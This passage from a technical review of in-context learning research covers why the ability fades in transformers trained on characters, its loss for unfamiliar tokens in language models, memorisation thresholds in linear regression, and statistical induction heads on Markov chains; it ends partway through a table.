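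Experiments with mixed networks give firmer evidence that the change happens in the first layer. The experimenters joined the second layer and output weights from the end of training to the first layer from each earlier checkpoint. For every checkpoint after the initial plateau, the mixed network reproduced the original network's test results. A second layer from a network that had lost in-context learning could therefore do it again when it received input from an early first layer.

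They also did the reverse, combining the first layer from one checkpoint with second layers from later ones. The mixed networks kept answering as the original network had at that checkpoint. If the first layer came from the period when in-context learning dominated, in-context learning dominated in the mixed network too.

The final network also shows signs of this history. A one-layer network can learn context-constrained in-weights learning, so the strategy does not require interaction between layers. Yet removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys lowered accuracy on the context-constrained test from 98.7% to 57.5%, and removing its contribution to the values lowered accuracy to 59.3%. An induction circuit depends on the same two contributions.

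### Why the lasting strategy helps the fading one

It is odd that in-context learning appears at all if training ends with another strategy, because it does not seem to be a necessary stage on the way. When Singh and colleagues prevented the first layer from attending to the previous token throughout training, in-context learning never appeared, but context-constrained in-weights learning developed on much the same timetable.

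In-context learning could also be an accident of the random starting weights, if some heads happen to begin close to the right solution. In one run, most of the attention to the previous token came from three first-layer heads. When the experimenters restarted the run from the same starting weights with those heads disabled, in-context learning still emerged, slightly later, using other heads.

The result is easier to explain if the lasting strategy helps in-context learning develop. The experimenters trained a new network on sequences in which the labels changed every time, so that only in-context learning could work. The network stayed on a long plateau and learned much more slowly than on the ordinary data, even though in-context learning had no rival strategy. It learned quickly when its second layer and output weights were copied from a fully trained network and held fixed.

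This fits Singh's 2024 experiments, in which an induction head formed slowly because several parts had to develop together. On ordinary bursty data, context-constrained in-weights learning also rewards attending to a label and copying it, so the second layer gets a training signal before any previous-token heads work well. Once the second layer can use the first layer's output, the first layer needs only a small change to move towards in-context learning.

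The borrowed second layer came from a network that had passed through a stage of in-context learning, so it might have kept something from that stage. The experimenters therefore trained another network only on sequences like those in the context-constrained test, which in-context learning cannot solve. Second layers from this network also enabled in-context learning, but only if they were taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences. Earlier ones had not learned enough, and later ones had probably become too specialised.

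Whether in-context learning appears also depends on how quickly the lasting strategy, context-constrained in-weights learning, develops. When the experimenters moved this network to ordinary bursty data early in its training, in-context learning appeared for a while and then faded. When they moved it after the lasting strategy had fully formed, in-context learning never appeared. The lasting strategy must therefore be developed enough to supply a usable second layer but still leave some loss for in-context learning to remove. This may also be why networks trained on few characters, or few drawings of each, often don't develop in-context learning.

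The word "coopetition" in the title comes from game theory, where it describes rivals that also cooperate. Here the cooperation takes place in the second layer and the competition in the first, where a head cannot attend mainly to the previous token and mainly to the current token at the same time.

### A toy loss with a preference and a competition

To check whether these ingredients are enough to produce the rise and fall, Singh and colleagues built a toy model with no images or attention. Each strategy needs three vectors to reach their target values. Two of the vectors are common to both strategies and stand for the second layer. The remaining vector is separate for each strategy and stands for its use of the first layer. In words, the loss is

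$$(\text{context error} + \mu)\times(\text{mixed error}) + \alpha\times(\text{overlap}).$$

The context error measures how far in-context learning is from its target, and the mixed error measures the same for context-constrained in-weights learning. The overlap is large when each strategy has a strong first-layer vector of its own.

The two errors are multiplied, so reducing either one lowers the loss. The parameter $\mu$ sets the lasting preference for the mixed strategy. With $\mu = 0.1$, perfect in-context learning still leaves 10% of the mixed error, whereas a perfect mixed strategy brings the product to zero. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the strength of the competition. The mixed strategy is slower to learn because its separate vector has 160 numbers, while that of in-context learning has 20.

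Gradient descent on this loss produces in-context learning first, because it is learned faster. The mixed error continues to fall slowly. The loss multiplies the context error by the mixed error, so once the mixed error is near zero, losing in-context learning barely raises the loss. Removing one of the two separate vectors would still lower the overlap term, and the one for in-context learning shrinks away.

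The toy model also predicted that the mixed strategy briefly gets worse when in-context learning is almost complete. The experimenters had not looked for this, but when they went back to the real network, they found a similar small increase in its loss on the context-constrained test.

However, the toy model assumes the preference for the mixed strategy rather than explaining it. It shows that a strategy that is learned quickly and shares parts with another can appear and then fade if the other is slightly better in the long run. Something in the real task must make in-context learning slightly worse than the mixed strategy.

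### Identical examples make in-context learning last

The 2023 paper had suggested a possible reason. In-context learning may always leave a little uncertainty, because the network must match the query with another person's drawing of the same character, and attention never puts all its weight on a single position. A network that uses memory instead connects the query with a fixed label, so it doesn't need to compare two varying drawings.

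In the toy model, in-context learning lasts if $\mu$ is zero. To bring the real task closer to this condition, Singh and colleagues made the matching example in the input identical to the query image. Each class still had 20 drawings in the training set, so memorising was no easier. In-context learning now persisted in the two-layer network, which followed the new pairing on the flip test until the end of the run.

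A repeat of the experiment used the larger network from 2023, with 12 layers and eight labelled images in each sequence. The three matching examples were exact copies of the query. In-context learning showed no sign of decline, but the run was too short for it to fade completely even in the ordinary version. The result therefore supports the explanation, but it is weaker evidence of how long the ability would last.

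Bratulić and colleagues found that exact copies help in-context learning emerge with photographs, and here such copies also help it persist. Ordinary text contains many exact matches, because a repeated word usually has the same tokens. The LLaMA-token experiment removed this advantage by treating five different tokens as one class. Copying in a language model may therefore be less likely to fade than the character experiments suggest.

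The claim that the two strategies share parts is harder to reconcile with Reddy's work and with *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, where the circuits for memorization and in-context learning appeared largely independent. The difference probably lies in the networks and tasks. Reddy's network had a classifier after its attention layers, which could store labels separately. The two-layer network here had no perceptrons, and its training input always included the correct label, so memorization could use the same copying heads as in-context learning.

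Fading also occurs where this circuit cannot be the cause. Wurgaft and colleagues observe it in a one-layer transformer that never forms induction heads, and Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, find it in a statistical method that forms no circuits at all. The swap between first-layer heads describes how one network changes its strategy, but the more general cause must involve which strategies work well on the data and how quickly a learner can pick them up.

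Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, locate the competition in the internal vectors instead of the heads. They trained transformers on the character task and compared the vectors at the query. The vectors clustered by character in networks with strong in-weights learning, while in those with strong in-context learning they varied with the label the character had in the current input. Few networks showed both patterns clearly.

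A larger image encoder nearly eliminated in-context learning, even though the transformer stayed the same size. Widening the transformer had a different effect in the 2023 experiments. A better image encoder represents each character more clearly, which makes memorization easier, while a wider transformer has more capacity for both memorization and in-context learning.

Chen and colleagues therefore designed a network that encodes the examples and the query separately and combines them only at the end. The network did well on both the in-context and the in-weights test. Their comparison of internal vectors used checkpoints of up to 100,000 steps, well before the decline began in the longest runs. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how the two abilities can coexist early in training than about whether separate encoding would prevent later fading.

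### Unfamiliar tokens in language models

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) looked for fading in models trained on natural text. They distinguish structural from conditional in-context learning. A model with the structural kind can do a task even when one of the tokens has a random vector, which carries no information from training. The conditional kind is ordinary in-context learning, where all the tokens are familiar.

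The difference matters because every token has a vector stored in the weights. In "The gluck is wug", a reader can tell from the structure that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective. Anand and colleagues tested for this ability in the MultiBERTs, a public set of models trained to fill in missing words in English text. They replaced the vectors for the noun and the adjective with random ones, then used a probe to read the part of speech from the model's internal vectors.

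Accuracy rose early in training and then fell to chance. For familiar words, the models also came to rely less on position and more on what they had memorised. For example, they came to treat "happy" in "The happy is dog" as an adjective, although it stands where a noun should be. In ordinary sentences, the benefit of context beyond the stored word vector became negligible, and it shrank faster for common words than for rare ones.

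That last measurement alone doesn't show a lost ability, because context adds little if the stored vector already reveals the part of speech. The reversed sentences are better evidence of a change in strategy, because there the stored vector and the context conflict.

Anand and colleagues also tested Pythia-1.4B, a language model that predicts the next token, with a syllogism:

> All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are

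The experimenters compared the probability of Z, the correct continuation, only with that of Y. When X, Y and Z were ordinary letters, accuracy kept improving until it was almost perfect. When X had a random vector, accuracy rose early and then fell below chance, so the same model lost one form of in-context learning while it gained another.

The loss affects words represented by new random vectors. During training, the vectors of real words move away from their random starting values and form groups, so a new random vector becomes unlike those the later layers usually receive. In the small networks that Anand and colleagues trained on an artificial grammar, structural in-context learning disappeared just as the word vectors began to separate into nouns and adjectives. An invented word in an ordinary prompt is less novel to a language model, because the tokenizer usually splits it into familiar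 fragments.

Some tokens in real vocabularies occur so rarely in training that their vectors remain almost random. Language models can give bizarre answers when asked to repeat such a token. In the artificial grammar, very skewed word frequencies also led to failures on rare words, but overall accuracy stayed high because those words hardly affected the average.

To preserve the ability, the experimenters used active forgetting, which resets all the word vectors to random values every 1,000 steps so that the rest of the network cannot rely on them. Structural in-context learning then lasted, but the network could no longer store useful facts about words in their vectors. Resetting the vectors only during an initial period, which Anand and colleagues call temporary forgetting, was a better compromise because the network kept its ability to handle new tokens and then memorised the common ones.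 L2 regularisation, the remedy from the 2023 experiments, did not preserve structural in-context learning.

They obtained similar results with a version of the character task that used tokens instead of images. Without resets, in-context learning faded for random tokens but persisted for familiar ones. A small share of the familiar tokens appeared with a changed label, so a network could not predict every label from memory alone. This may have helped conditional in-context learning persist in a task where other networks had lost it.

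They also tried a milder method on an already trained model, GPT-2 large. They trained it on Wikipedia text for another 2,000 steps, giving about 10% of the tokens random vectors and restoring the original vectors after every step. Accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy on ordinary syllogisms hardly changed, from 93.3% to 92.3%. Further training on the same text without the random vectors did not help with unseen tokens. This rapid recovery suggests that the model still had most of the mechanism for the task and had mainly become unable to apply it to unfamiliar vectors. The result is a proof of concept on one simple form of reasoning.

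### Few-shot ability in large models

No published experiment appears to show a large language model losing its general few-shot ability through longer pretraining, as the character networks did. The 2023 paper did not test any large language models, which Singh and colleagues call perhaps its most significant limitation.

The available evidence suggests that in-context learning grows with longer training. In the seven Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt followed, few-shot accuracy kept rising until the end of training, although induction scores levelled off or dipped slightly. A dip in induction scores therefore does not necessarily mean that a model is losing its ability to use examples.

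A single accuracy figure can also hide opposite changes, as the syllogisms with ordinary and random tokens show. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) separates several parts of in-context learning in a controlled task and finds that they develop on different schedules in language models. For example, the value requested in a prompt begins to influence the model's scores before the correct answer scores highest. This is a reason to test copying, following new pairings and recalling a familiar task separately, although the finding comes from one task in a few encodings.

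Public checkpoints make such tests possible. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) uses the whole Pythia series to study how in-context learning depends on model size and training data. But a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is an imperfect substitute for a model whose training was meant to end there. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained fully on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did worse on general tests and mathematics problems. One reason is that developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which improves the finished model.

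Early checkpoints could conceal fading if they make short training look worse than it is. Accuracy may then seem to rise throughout a run even when a complete shorter run would have done equally well. Training separate models of the same size, each to the end of its own schedule, would give a cleaner comparison. The flip test would be particularly useful because it shows when memory begins to override the prompt.

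There is better evidence that overtraining can harm later fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) examined this with checkpoints of OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and Amber-7B. But unlike in-context learning, fine-tuning changes the weights, so a model that fine-tunes poorly may still learn well from examples in a prompt.

Several features of language-model training could delay or prevent the fading. Text has a large vocabulary with a skewed distribution, and both having many classes and moderate skew delayed the fading in the character task. Developers also commonly use weight decay, which is closely related to L2 regularisation.

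Perhaps more important, memorisation competes less with in-context learning when a model trains on text. The character networks could in principle answer every training sequence from memory, after training on each character thousands or even a million times. A language model keeps receiving new documents with names, events and arguments it cannot have memorised, so using the context continues to help. The classification task of Dragutinović and colleagues is an extreme case, because its training covers about 410 million different sets of class centres. These are far too many for the network to memorise, so memorisation cannot compete with in-context learning.

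The risk is greater where the same pairings recur often. A model trained on the usual labels for film reviews many thousands of times may answer from memory even when a prompt redefines them. Bryan Chan's experiment with Gemini Nano 1 produced a small version of this effect. A language model could become less responsive to examples on its most familiar tasks while its average few-shot accuracy continued to rise.

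## Linear regression on a limited set of tasks: generalising first, memorising later

Unlike the character task, linear regression has formulas for what a network should answer if it relies only on memory and if it relies only on the examples. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on inputs and outputs of linear functions, as the gradient-descent experiments did, but took the functions from a fixed list. They compared each network with the best predictor given the list, and with the best predictor given only the distribution from which the list came.

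A task in this setting is a vector $w$ of eight numbers. Before training, the experimenters draw $M$ tasks from a standard normal distribution, and $M$ is the task diversity. For each training sequence they pick one of these tasks at random, draw 16 new inputs $x_k$, each also a vector of eight numbers, and compute the outputs

$$y_k = w\cdot x_k + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The network predicts every output from the current input and the pairs before it, and its loss is the squared error. The inputs and the noise are always new, so the network can memorise tasks but not sequences. To test it on unfamiliar tasks, the experimenters draw new vectors from the same normal distribution.

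### The memorising and the generalising predictor

Both predictors estimate the task from the examples and multiply the estimate by the query, $\hat w\cdot x_q$. The memorising predictor assumes that the task is on the list. Its estimate is a weighted average of the training tasks $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_{i} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_i = \sum_{j}\big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2.$$

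$E_i$ is the squared error that task $i$ makes on the examples, so tasks that fit well get nearly all the weight.

The generalising predictor assumes only that the task comes from the normal distribution. Its estimate is ridge regression,

$$\hat w_{\text{gen}} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y,$$

where $X$ has the example inputs as rows, $y$ lists their outputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $\sigma^2 I$ pulls the estimate towards zero, and it matters less as examples accumulate.

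Suppose inputs are single numbers and the list has two tasks, with slopes −1 and 1. The first example is $x=1$, $y=0.5$. Slope 1 gives a squared error of 0.25 and slope −1 gives 2.25. With $\sigma^2=0.25$, the two slopes get weights $e^{-0.5}$ and $e^{-4.5}$ respectively, a ratio of about 55 to 1, so the memorising slope is 0.96. The generalising slope is $0.5/(1+0.25)=0.4$.

If the true slope is 0.5, further examples help only the generalising predictor, ridge regression. After the first example has appeared four times, ridge regression gives a slope of 0.47, while the memorising predictor gives 1.00. The memorising predictor is better on a task from the list. After one example, $x=1$, $y=1$, it gives a slope of 0.999, while ridge regression gives 0.8.

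As the list of training tasks gets longer, the tasks fill more of the space and the two predictors become more alike. But for any finite list, the memorising predictor has the lowest possible training loss, so a network that fully minimised its training loss would memorise.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

The main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 training tasks, its errors closely followed the memorising predictor's, and it did very well on those tasks but poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, it moved towards ridge regression much faster than the memorising predictor did and became far better than it on new tasks.

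This change was gradual. To look for a sharper boundary, Raventós and colleagues trained on two or four times as many sequences without adding tasks. With up to 16,384 tasks ($2^{14}$), the extra data made the network memorise more. With 32,768 ($2^{15}$) or more, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though the network saw each task more often. The threshold therefore lies between these two numbers. At 32,768 tasks, the network saw each task about 3,900 times even in the shortest run. The researchers infer that with unlimited data per task, the change from memorising to generalising would become perfectly sharp.

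The threshold depends on the network and on the data:

| Setting | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Main network, 8 layers | $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ tasks |
| Small network, 4 layers | $2^{11}$ to $2^{12}$ tasks |
| 12-layer network, inputs of 8, 16 and 32 numbers | about $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks |
| More weight decay | lower |
| More layers or longer vectors in the small network | higher |

Doubling the input length roughly doubled the threshold, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. With about a million tasks, the network stayed close to ridge regression at all three input lengths, while the memorising predictor fell further behind as inputs got longer. Weight decay favoured the general method, as L2 regularisation did in the character task, but it also made the predictions worse.

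A network with limited capacity might store its training tasks imprecisely and so cover some new tasks by accident. To test this, the experimenters replaced each training task in the memorising predictor with a narrow normal distribution centred on it, and tuned the width for the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred predictor. They also tested tasks between pairs of training tasks. At the midpoint, a network trained on 32 tasks was no better than the memorising predictor, one trained on 1,024 fell between the two predictors, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

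### Bayesian for which distribution

Both formulas are exact Bayesian predictions, and they differ only in the prior. The memorising predictor's prior gives each task on the list a probability of $1/M$ and every other task zero. The generalising predictor's prior is the normal distribution.

Above the threshold, the network is therefore not Bayesian for its training distribution, since it does not make the best possible predictions for that distribution. It is close to Bayesian for the wider distribution, from which it has seen only a finite sample. The experimenters fixed this wider prior before training, so they did not choose it to fit the network's behaviour.

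When the experimenters drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, networks above the threshold learned the best predictor for that distribution rather than defaulting to ridge regression.

This result limits the scope of Xie and colleagues' explanation but does not contradict their theorem, which assumes that the network fits its training distribution exactly. A transformer comes close to meeting that assumption when it is trained on few tasks, but not when the number of tasks exceeds the threshold.

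### A detour during training

Panwar and colleagues had noticed that, with an intermediate number of tasks, the error on new tasks first falls and then rises during training. To study this rise, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on linear regression for 150,000 steps and saved each one about 2,200 times along the way. All the networks started from the same weights, and every longer list of tasks contained the shorter ones.

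| Tasks in training | Course of training |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | straight to the memorising predictor |
| 6–8 | a partial dip in the error on new tasks |
| 16–128 | towards ridge regression, then to the memorising predictor |
| 182–256 | towards ridge regression, then part of the way back |
| 362 or more | to ridge regression, with no return |

The error on new tasks began to rise later when the list of tasks was longer. It was lowest after about 2,600 steps with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128.

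Carroll and colleagues found the boundary at a few hundred tasks, compared with many thousands in the 2023 experiments. Their networks had fewer layers and wider vectors, and the noise variance was half as large. They also sorted the networks by their state at the end of training, whereas the earlier threshold is the point at which the effect of additional data changes. The two numbers are therefore not directly comparable, and neither is a fixed property of the regression task.

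Different changes in a network's predictions can produce the same fall and rise in error, so Carroll and colleagues also compared the predictions themselves. They ran every saved copy of each network on the same 512 sequences, all from a task that every network had trained on, and used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the predictions varied. The first direction mostly tracked progress in training. The second corresponded to the difference between memorising and generalising, although the analysis used neither formula. As the number of tasks grew towards the threshold, the networks' paths bent further towards ridge regression.

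Much of this second direction came from predictions made after two to four examples. These are too few to determine eight unknown numbers, so the predictions depend heavily on the prior. The method can produce curved paths even from random drift, and Carroll and colleagues trust the bend only because it coincides with the change in error on new tasks.

They explain the detour as a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training. Their model is Bayesian inference over the network's weights, which is separate from Bayesian inference within a prompt. After $n$ training samples, the log odds in favour of the generalising solution are approximately

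$$(\lambda_{\text{mem}}-\lambda_{\text{gen}})\log n \;-\; (\ell_{\text{gen}}-\ell_{\text{mem}})\,n,$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss and $\lambda$ the complexity of each solution. If memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 but adds 10 to the complexity, the simpler solution has the advantage until about 9,100 samples. With a loss difference of 0.005, it keeps the advantage until about 19,800. A longer list of tasks narrows the loss difference and should make memorising more complex, and both changes delay the turn.

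They measured complexity by randomly disturbing the trained networks' weights and recording how much the loss rose. A solution counts as simple if many kinds of disturbance barely raise its loss. The complexity of the memorising networks increased with the number of tasks and overtook that of the generalising networks at about the point where the detour began, as predicted. Unexpectedly, the memorising networks' complexity stopped increasing above 32 tasks, possibly because those networks had memorised their tasks incompletely. The formula also describes ideal Bayesian inference, and it is unknown how closely gradient descent follows it.

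### Kernel regression and the order of learning

Turnbull and Simon found the same sequence of generalising and then memorising in kernel regression, which has no attention heads and no layers to train. It treats the whole prompt, examples and query together, as one long vector $z$ and predicts

$$\hat f(z) = \sum_i a_i\,K(z, z_i).$$

The $z_i$ are the training prompts, and the kernel $K$ measures how similar two prompts are. The method learns only the coefficients $a_i$ from the data. Because $K$ is fixed from the start, the method cannot do feature learning, in which a network develops its own representation of the input.

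Turnbull and Simon consider kernels that depend only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them. Such a kernel is approximately a sum of powers of $z\cdot z'$ with rapidly shrinking coefficients. A function built from products of three numbers in the prompt has degree three and corresponds to the third power. Kernel regression therefore learns low-degree functions first and needs much more data for high-degree ones.

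They then split the memorising predictor into parts of increasing degree. Only odd degrees contribute:

| Degree | What the part adds | Highest statistic of the task list it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a prediction from the average training task | mean |
| 3 | a correction from $\sum_i y_i x_i$ | covariance |
| 5 | a pull towards the training tasks | skewness |
| 7 | a further pull towards the training tasks | kurtosis |

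The degree-three part multiplies each output by its input and by the query, then sums the results, as one gradient step from zero does. Ridge regression comes close to this sum when there are many examples, because $X^{\top}X$ is then nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, and inverting it only rescales the sum.

The two-slope example shows why this part generalises even when the list is tiny. Suppose each prompt has 16 examples with inputs from a standard normal distribution, and the learner can estimate the slope only as a multiple of $s=\sum_i x_i y_i$. The multiple with the lowest error on the training tasks is the average of $ws$ divided by the average of $s^2$, which is $16/292$, or $1/18.25$. For a new task with slope 0.5, $s$ is 8 on average, so the learner estimates a slope of about 0.44. Ridge regression gives about 0.49, and the memorising predictor gives 1.00.

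The learner was trained on just the slopes −1 and 1, but its multiple depends only on their mean and variance. These are 0 and 1, the same as for the standard normal distribution, so at this degree training on the list gives the same multiple as training on the whole distribution. The average fourth power of the slope does differ, at 1 for the list and 3 for the normal distribution, but only parts of higher degree use it.

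The same applies to longer lists. A normal distribution is completely described by its mean and covariance. A finite sample from it also has some skewness and excess kurtosis by chance, and a learner that fits these chance features is memorising the list. The features shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt M$ as the list grows. On this account, a more diverse set of tasks helps mainly because its statistics are closer to those of the normal distribution.

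The match with ridge regression is only approximate. If there are $L$ examples with inputs of $d$ numbers, the parts up to degree three give, on average, the estimate

$$\bar w + \frac{L}{L+d+1}\,(w-\bar w),$$

where $w$ is the true task and $\bar w$ the average training task. With 16 examples and eight numbers, this covers 64% of the distance from the average task to the true one. If the tasks have no skewness, degree five adds a useful part worth another 21%. So the boundary between generalising and memorising does not fall exactly after degree three.

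This theory describes both stages in one model. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) solves the training of a single linear attention layer exactly, but such a layer cannot express the memorising predictor, so it cannot shift towards memorising later in training.

### Tests with fixed features

Turnbull and Simon first tested kernel regression on 16 tasks, with inputs of five numbers and seven examples per prompt. The measured errors closely followed the theory up to 50,000 training prompts, the most they could run. The theory predicts that the error on new tasks rises again with more data, but the curve showing this extends to $10^{12}$ prompts, so they did not observe the memorising stage in kernel regression. They also made the problem easier by using a kernel that omits many of the terms the task doesn't need.

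They also trained two-layer networks whose first layer had fixed random weights. Such a network approximates kernel regression and can process far more prompts. With eight tasks, its error on new tasks fell once it had learned the degree-three part, after 100,000 to a million prompts, then rose again after about 10 million, as it learned the degree-five part. This is direct evidence that a model can generalise and then memorise without forming or replacing any circuit. It does not rule out the competition between first-layer heads in the character task, which may be how an attention network carries out a similar change.

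In another test, the list had only four tasks, and each input consisted of three numbers. The experimenters placed the tasks at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, which gives them a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction. With 96 examples per prompt, the network generalised almost perfectly to new tasks and had not started to memorise after nearly a billion training prompts. This was a single run, but it shows that the number of tasks can be a poor guide to whether a network will keep generalising, since the transformers in the other experiments needed hundreds or thousands of tasks to do so.

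Turnbull and Simon also varied the number of tasks from 1 to 1,024 and obtained curves much like those of the 2023 transformers. With up to four tasks, the network performed like the memorising predictor on new tasks, and it improved as the number of tasks rose to about 64. However, they stopped each run once the network was close to the best degree-three solution, and they estimate that it would have needed at least 100 times more data to begin learning the degree-five solution. The experiment therefore reproduces the gradual improvement with more tasks, but not the threshold, which concerns what happens when training continues.

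### Removing higher-order statistics from the task set

Transformers do learn features, so they need not follow a theory of fixed ones. Turnbull and Simon tested whether they do by changing the statistics of the task list while keeping its length at 256. They trained 12-layer transformers for 300,000 steps on inputs of eight numbers and adjusted every list to have a mean of exactly zero and the same variance in all directions. The lists differed in their higher-order statistics:

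| Task list | Skewness | Size of the fourth-order statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random draws | left as drawn | 5.2–5.7 | generalised, then memorised earliest |
| Symmetric, reduced kurtosis | none | 2.4 | generalised for longer |
| Symmetric, kurtosis removed | none | at most 0.002 | generalised to the end of training |

A symmetric list of tasks includes the negative of every task, so its skewness and all other odd-order statistics are zero. The experimenters then adjusted the tasks numerically until the kurtosis reached the chosen value.

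The results follow the order the theory predicts. A symmetric list has no skewness, so memorising has to start from the kurtosis at degree seven. If the list also has no kurtosis, memorising has to start later, from still higher-order statistics. List length cannot explain the difference, since all three lists had 256 tasks. The memorising predictor differs slightly between the lists, but too little to explain when memorising began.

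The two symmetric lists provide the cleanest comparison. The ordinary list differs from them in skewness and kurtosis and lacks their pairs of opposite tasks, so its earlier memorising could have more than one cause. The experiment shows that these statistics control when a transformer memorises, but not that the transformer learns the same polynomials in the same order as a kernel. Showing that would require measuring each part of its predictions during training.

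### Whether memorising always comes in the end

The kernel account and the trade-off between loss and complexity both imply that a model should eventually memorise any finite list of tasks. But above the threshold, the transformers never did so during the experiments.

Short training does not seem to be the reason. Raventós and colleagues trained the small network four times as long, on about a billion sequences, and the threshold did not move. They also measured when each network came closest to ridge regression. Up to 1,024 tasks, this time grew in proportion to $M^{0.47}$, so doubling the number of tasks increased it by about 39%. If the pattern had continued, networks trained on somewhat more tasks would have started moving away from ridge regression before the run ended. Instead, they kept approaching it until the end. In the experiments of Carroll and colleagues, the network with 362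 tasks had its lowest error on new tasks after 28,300 steps, and it still behaved like ridge regression at step 150,000.

Under the kernel account, these tests look weaker, because each further degree can take a hundred times more data, and a run four times as long may not reach it. But the account would have to explain why the delay grew slowly up to 1,024 tasks and then lengthened abruptly. The 2023 experiments also lowered the learning rate towards the end, which complicates the comparison because it leaves a network less able to change late in the run.

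Limited capacity may also play a part. Memorising the list doesn't help a network that cannot store it accurately, and in both sets of transformer experiments smaller networks had lower thresholds. Carroll and colleagues also suggest that networks may lose their ability to change. The threshold roughly coincides with a stage when the measured complexity falls in all their networks, and in similar networks many weights shrink to zero at that stage. The researchers reached no firm conclusion.

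The kernel account is not yet precise enough to settle the question. It predicts error from the number of training prompts, not training time, because kernel regression finds its best fit in a single calculation. The transformers received new prompts at every step, so longer training also meant more data, but the two are not interchangeable. In one test, Turnbull and Simon calculated the best fit for a random-feature model directly, and it did better than the memorising predictor on new tasks with about 4,000 prompts. A similar model trained by gradient descent needed at least 100,000.

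The account is also new and comes from a preprint. The ordering of the polynomials was checked numerically for several kernels but has not been proved in general. The formula for the error fails when inputs are single numbers. The experiments used inputs of three to eight numbers, while a language model represents each token by thousands of numbers.

Finally, the theory assumes that tasks come from a normal distribution, so any structure in the task list beyond the covariance is sampling noise. The Laplace distribution has excess kurtosis, so a network needs higher-order statistics to generalise well. The networks above the threshold generalised well without memorising their list, which means they learned the distribution's kurtosis but not the sampling noise. A kernel might do the same if the list were long enough to make the noise small, but Turnbull and Simon did not test that case.

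## Markov chains: four strategies, their circuits and the boundaries between them

The regression experiments identified the function a network computes, but usually not the circuit that computes it. Markov chains make it easier to find both. There are exact formulas for memorising and for generalising, as in regression, and a network can generalise with an induction head.

A Markov chain generates a sequence of states in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The chain's transition matrix lists these probabilities. Suppose a network reads A B A C A B A and has to predict the next state. If it uses unigram counts, meaning how often each state has appeared, it gives A a probability of 4/7, B 2/7 and C 1/7. If it uses bigram counts, meaning how often each state has followed the current state, A, it gives B 2/3 and C 1/3. The unigram counts make A the best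 guess, although A has never followed A in this sequence.

### From single counts to pair counts

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on chains with two or three states. Every sequence came from a new random transition matrix, so the networks could not memorise a fixed set of chains. The networks first gave every state the same probability, then based their predictions on how often each state had appeared in the sequence. The loss hardly changed for a long stretch, then dropped again as they switched to counts of consecutive pairs of states. This last drop never occurred in one-layer networks.

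After the drop, the attention patterns matched those of an induction head. The second layer attended to every state that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and averaged them. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. In the example, it attends to B, C and B, so it gives B twice the probability of C.

If all transition matrices are equally likely beforehand, adding one to each count predicts slightly better than plain counting. This is the Bayesian prediction, and it gives B a probability of $(2+1)/(3+3)=1/2$, C 1/3 and A 1/6. Plain counting would give A zero, but three observations are too few to rule out that A sometimes follows A.

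An induction head can make corrections of this kind, as D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) show in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*. Suppose the head gives a state a weight of 9 if the state before it matches the current one, and a weight of 1 if it does not. The matches B, C and B have a total weight of 27, and the three remaining states, all A, have a total weight of 3, so the head predicts B with probability 0.6, C with 0.3 and A with 0.1. The head can also use a special token at the start of every sequence. If it always attends to this token to some degree, the effect is the same as adding a constant to every count. Either the strength of the match or the attention to the start token can therefore act as a prior. D'Angelo and colleagues report that trained transformers use added counts when a start token is available and rely on the softer matching when it is not.

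Learning single counts first seems to delay the better strategy of using pair counts. Edelman and colleagues also trained networks on chains whose single counts carry no information, and these networks learned pair counts much faster, even when tested on the original chains. In their simplified model, early training pushes the first layer towards reading the current state, which suits single counts, but an induction head needs that layer to read the previous state. In Singh and colleagues' character experiments, by contrast, a rival strategy sped up in-context learning because it trained a second layer that in-context learning could also use.

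### Four strategies for a fixed list of chains

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, added the possibility of memorising. They drew a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 chains, each with 10 states, and trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 512 states from these chains. A network can generalise by using only the counts in the sequence, or it can memorise the chains and use the counts to work out which one produced the sequence. Either approach can use counts of single states or of pairs, which makes four strategies.

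A small example shows how they differ. Suppose the list has two chains with states A and B. One switches state with probability 0.9 at each step and the other with probability 0.1. After the sequence A B A B, the strategies predict:

| Strategy | Reasoning | Probability that A is next |
|---|---|---|
| Generalise from single counts | A and B are equally common | 0.50 |
| Generalise from pair counts | A has followed B once; add one to each count | 0.67 |
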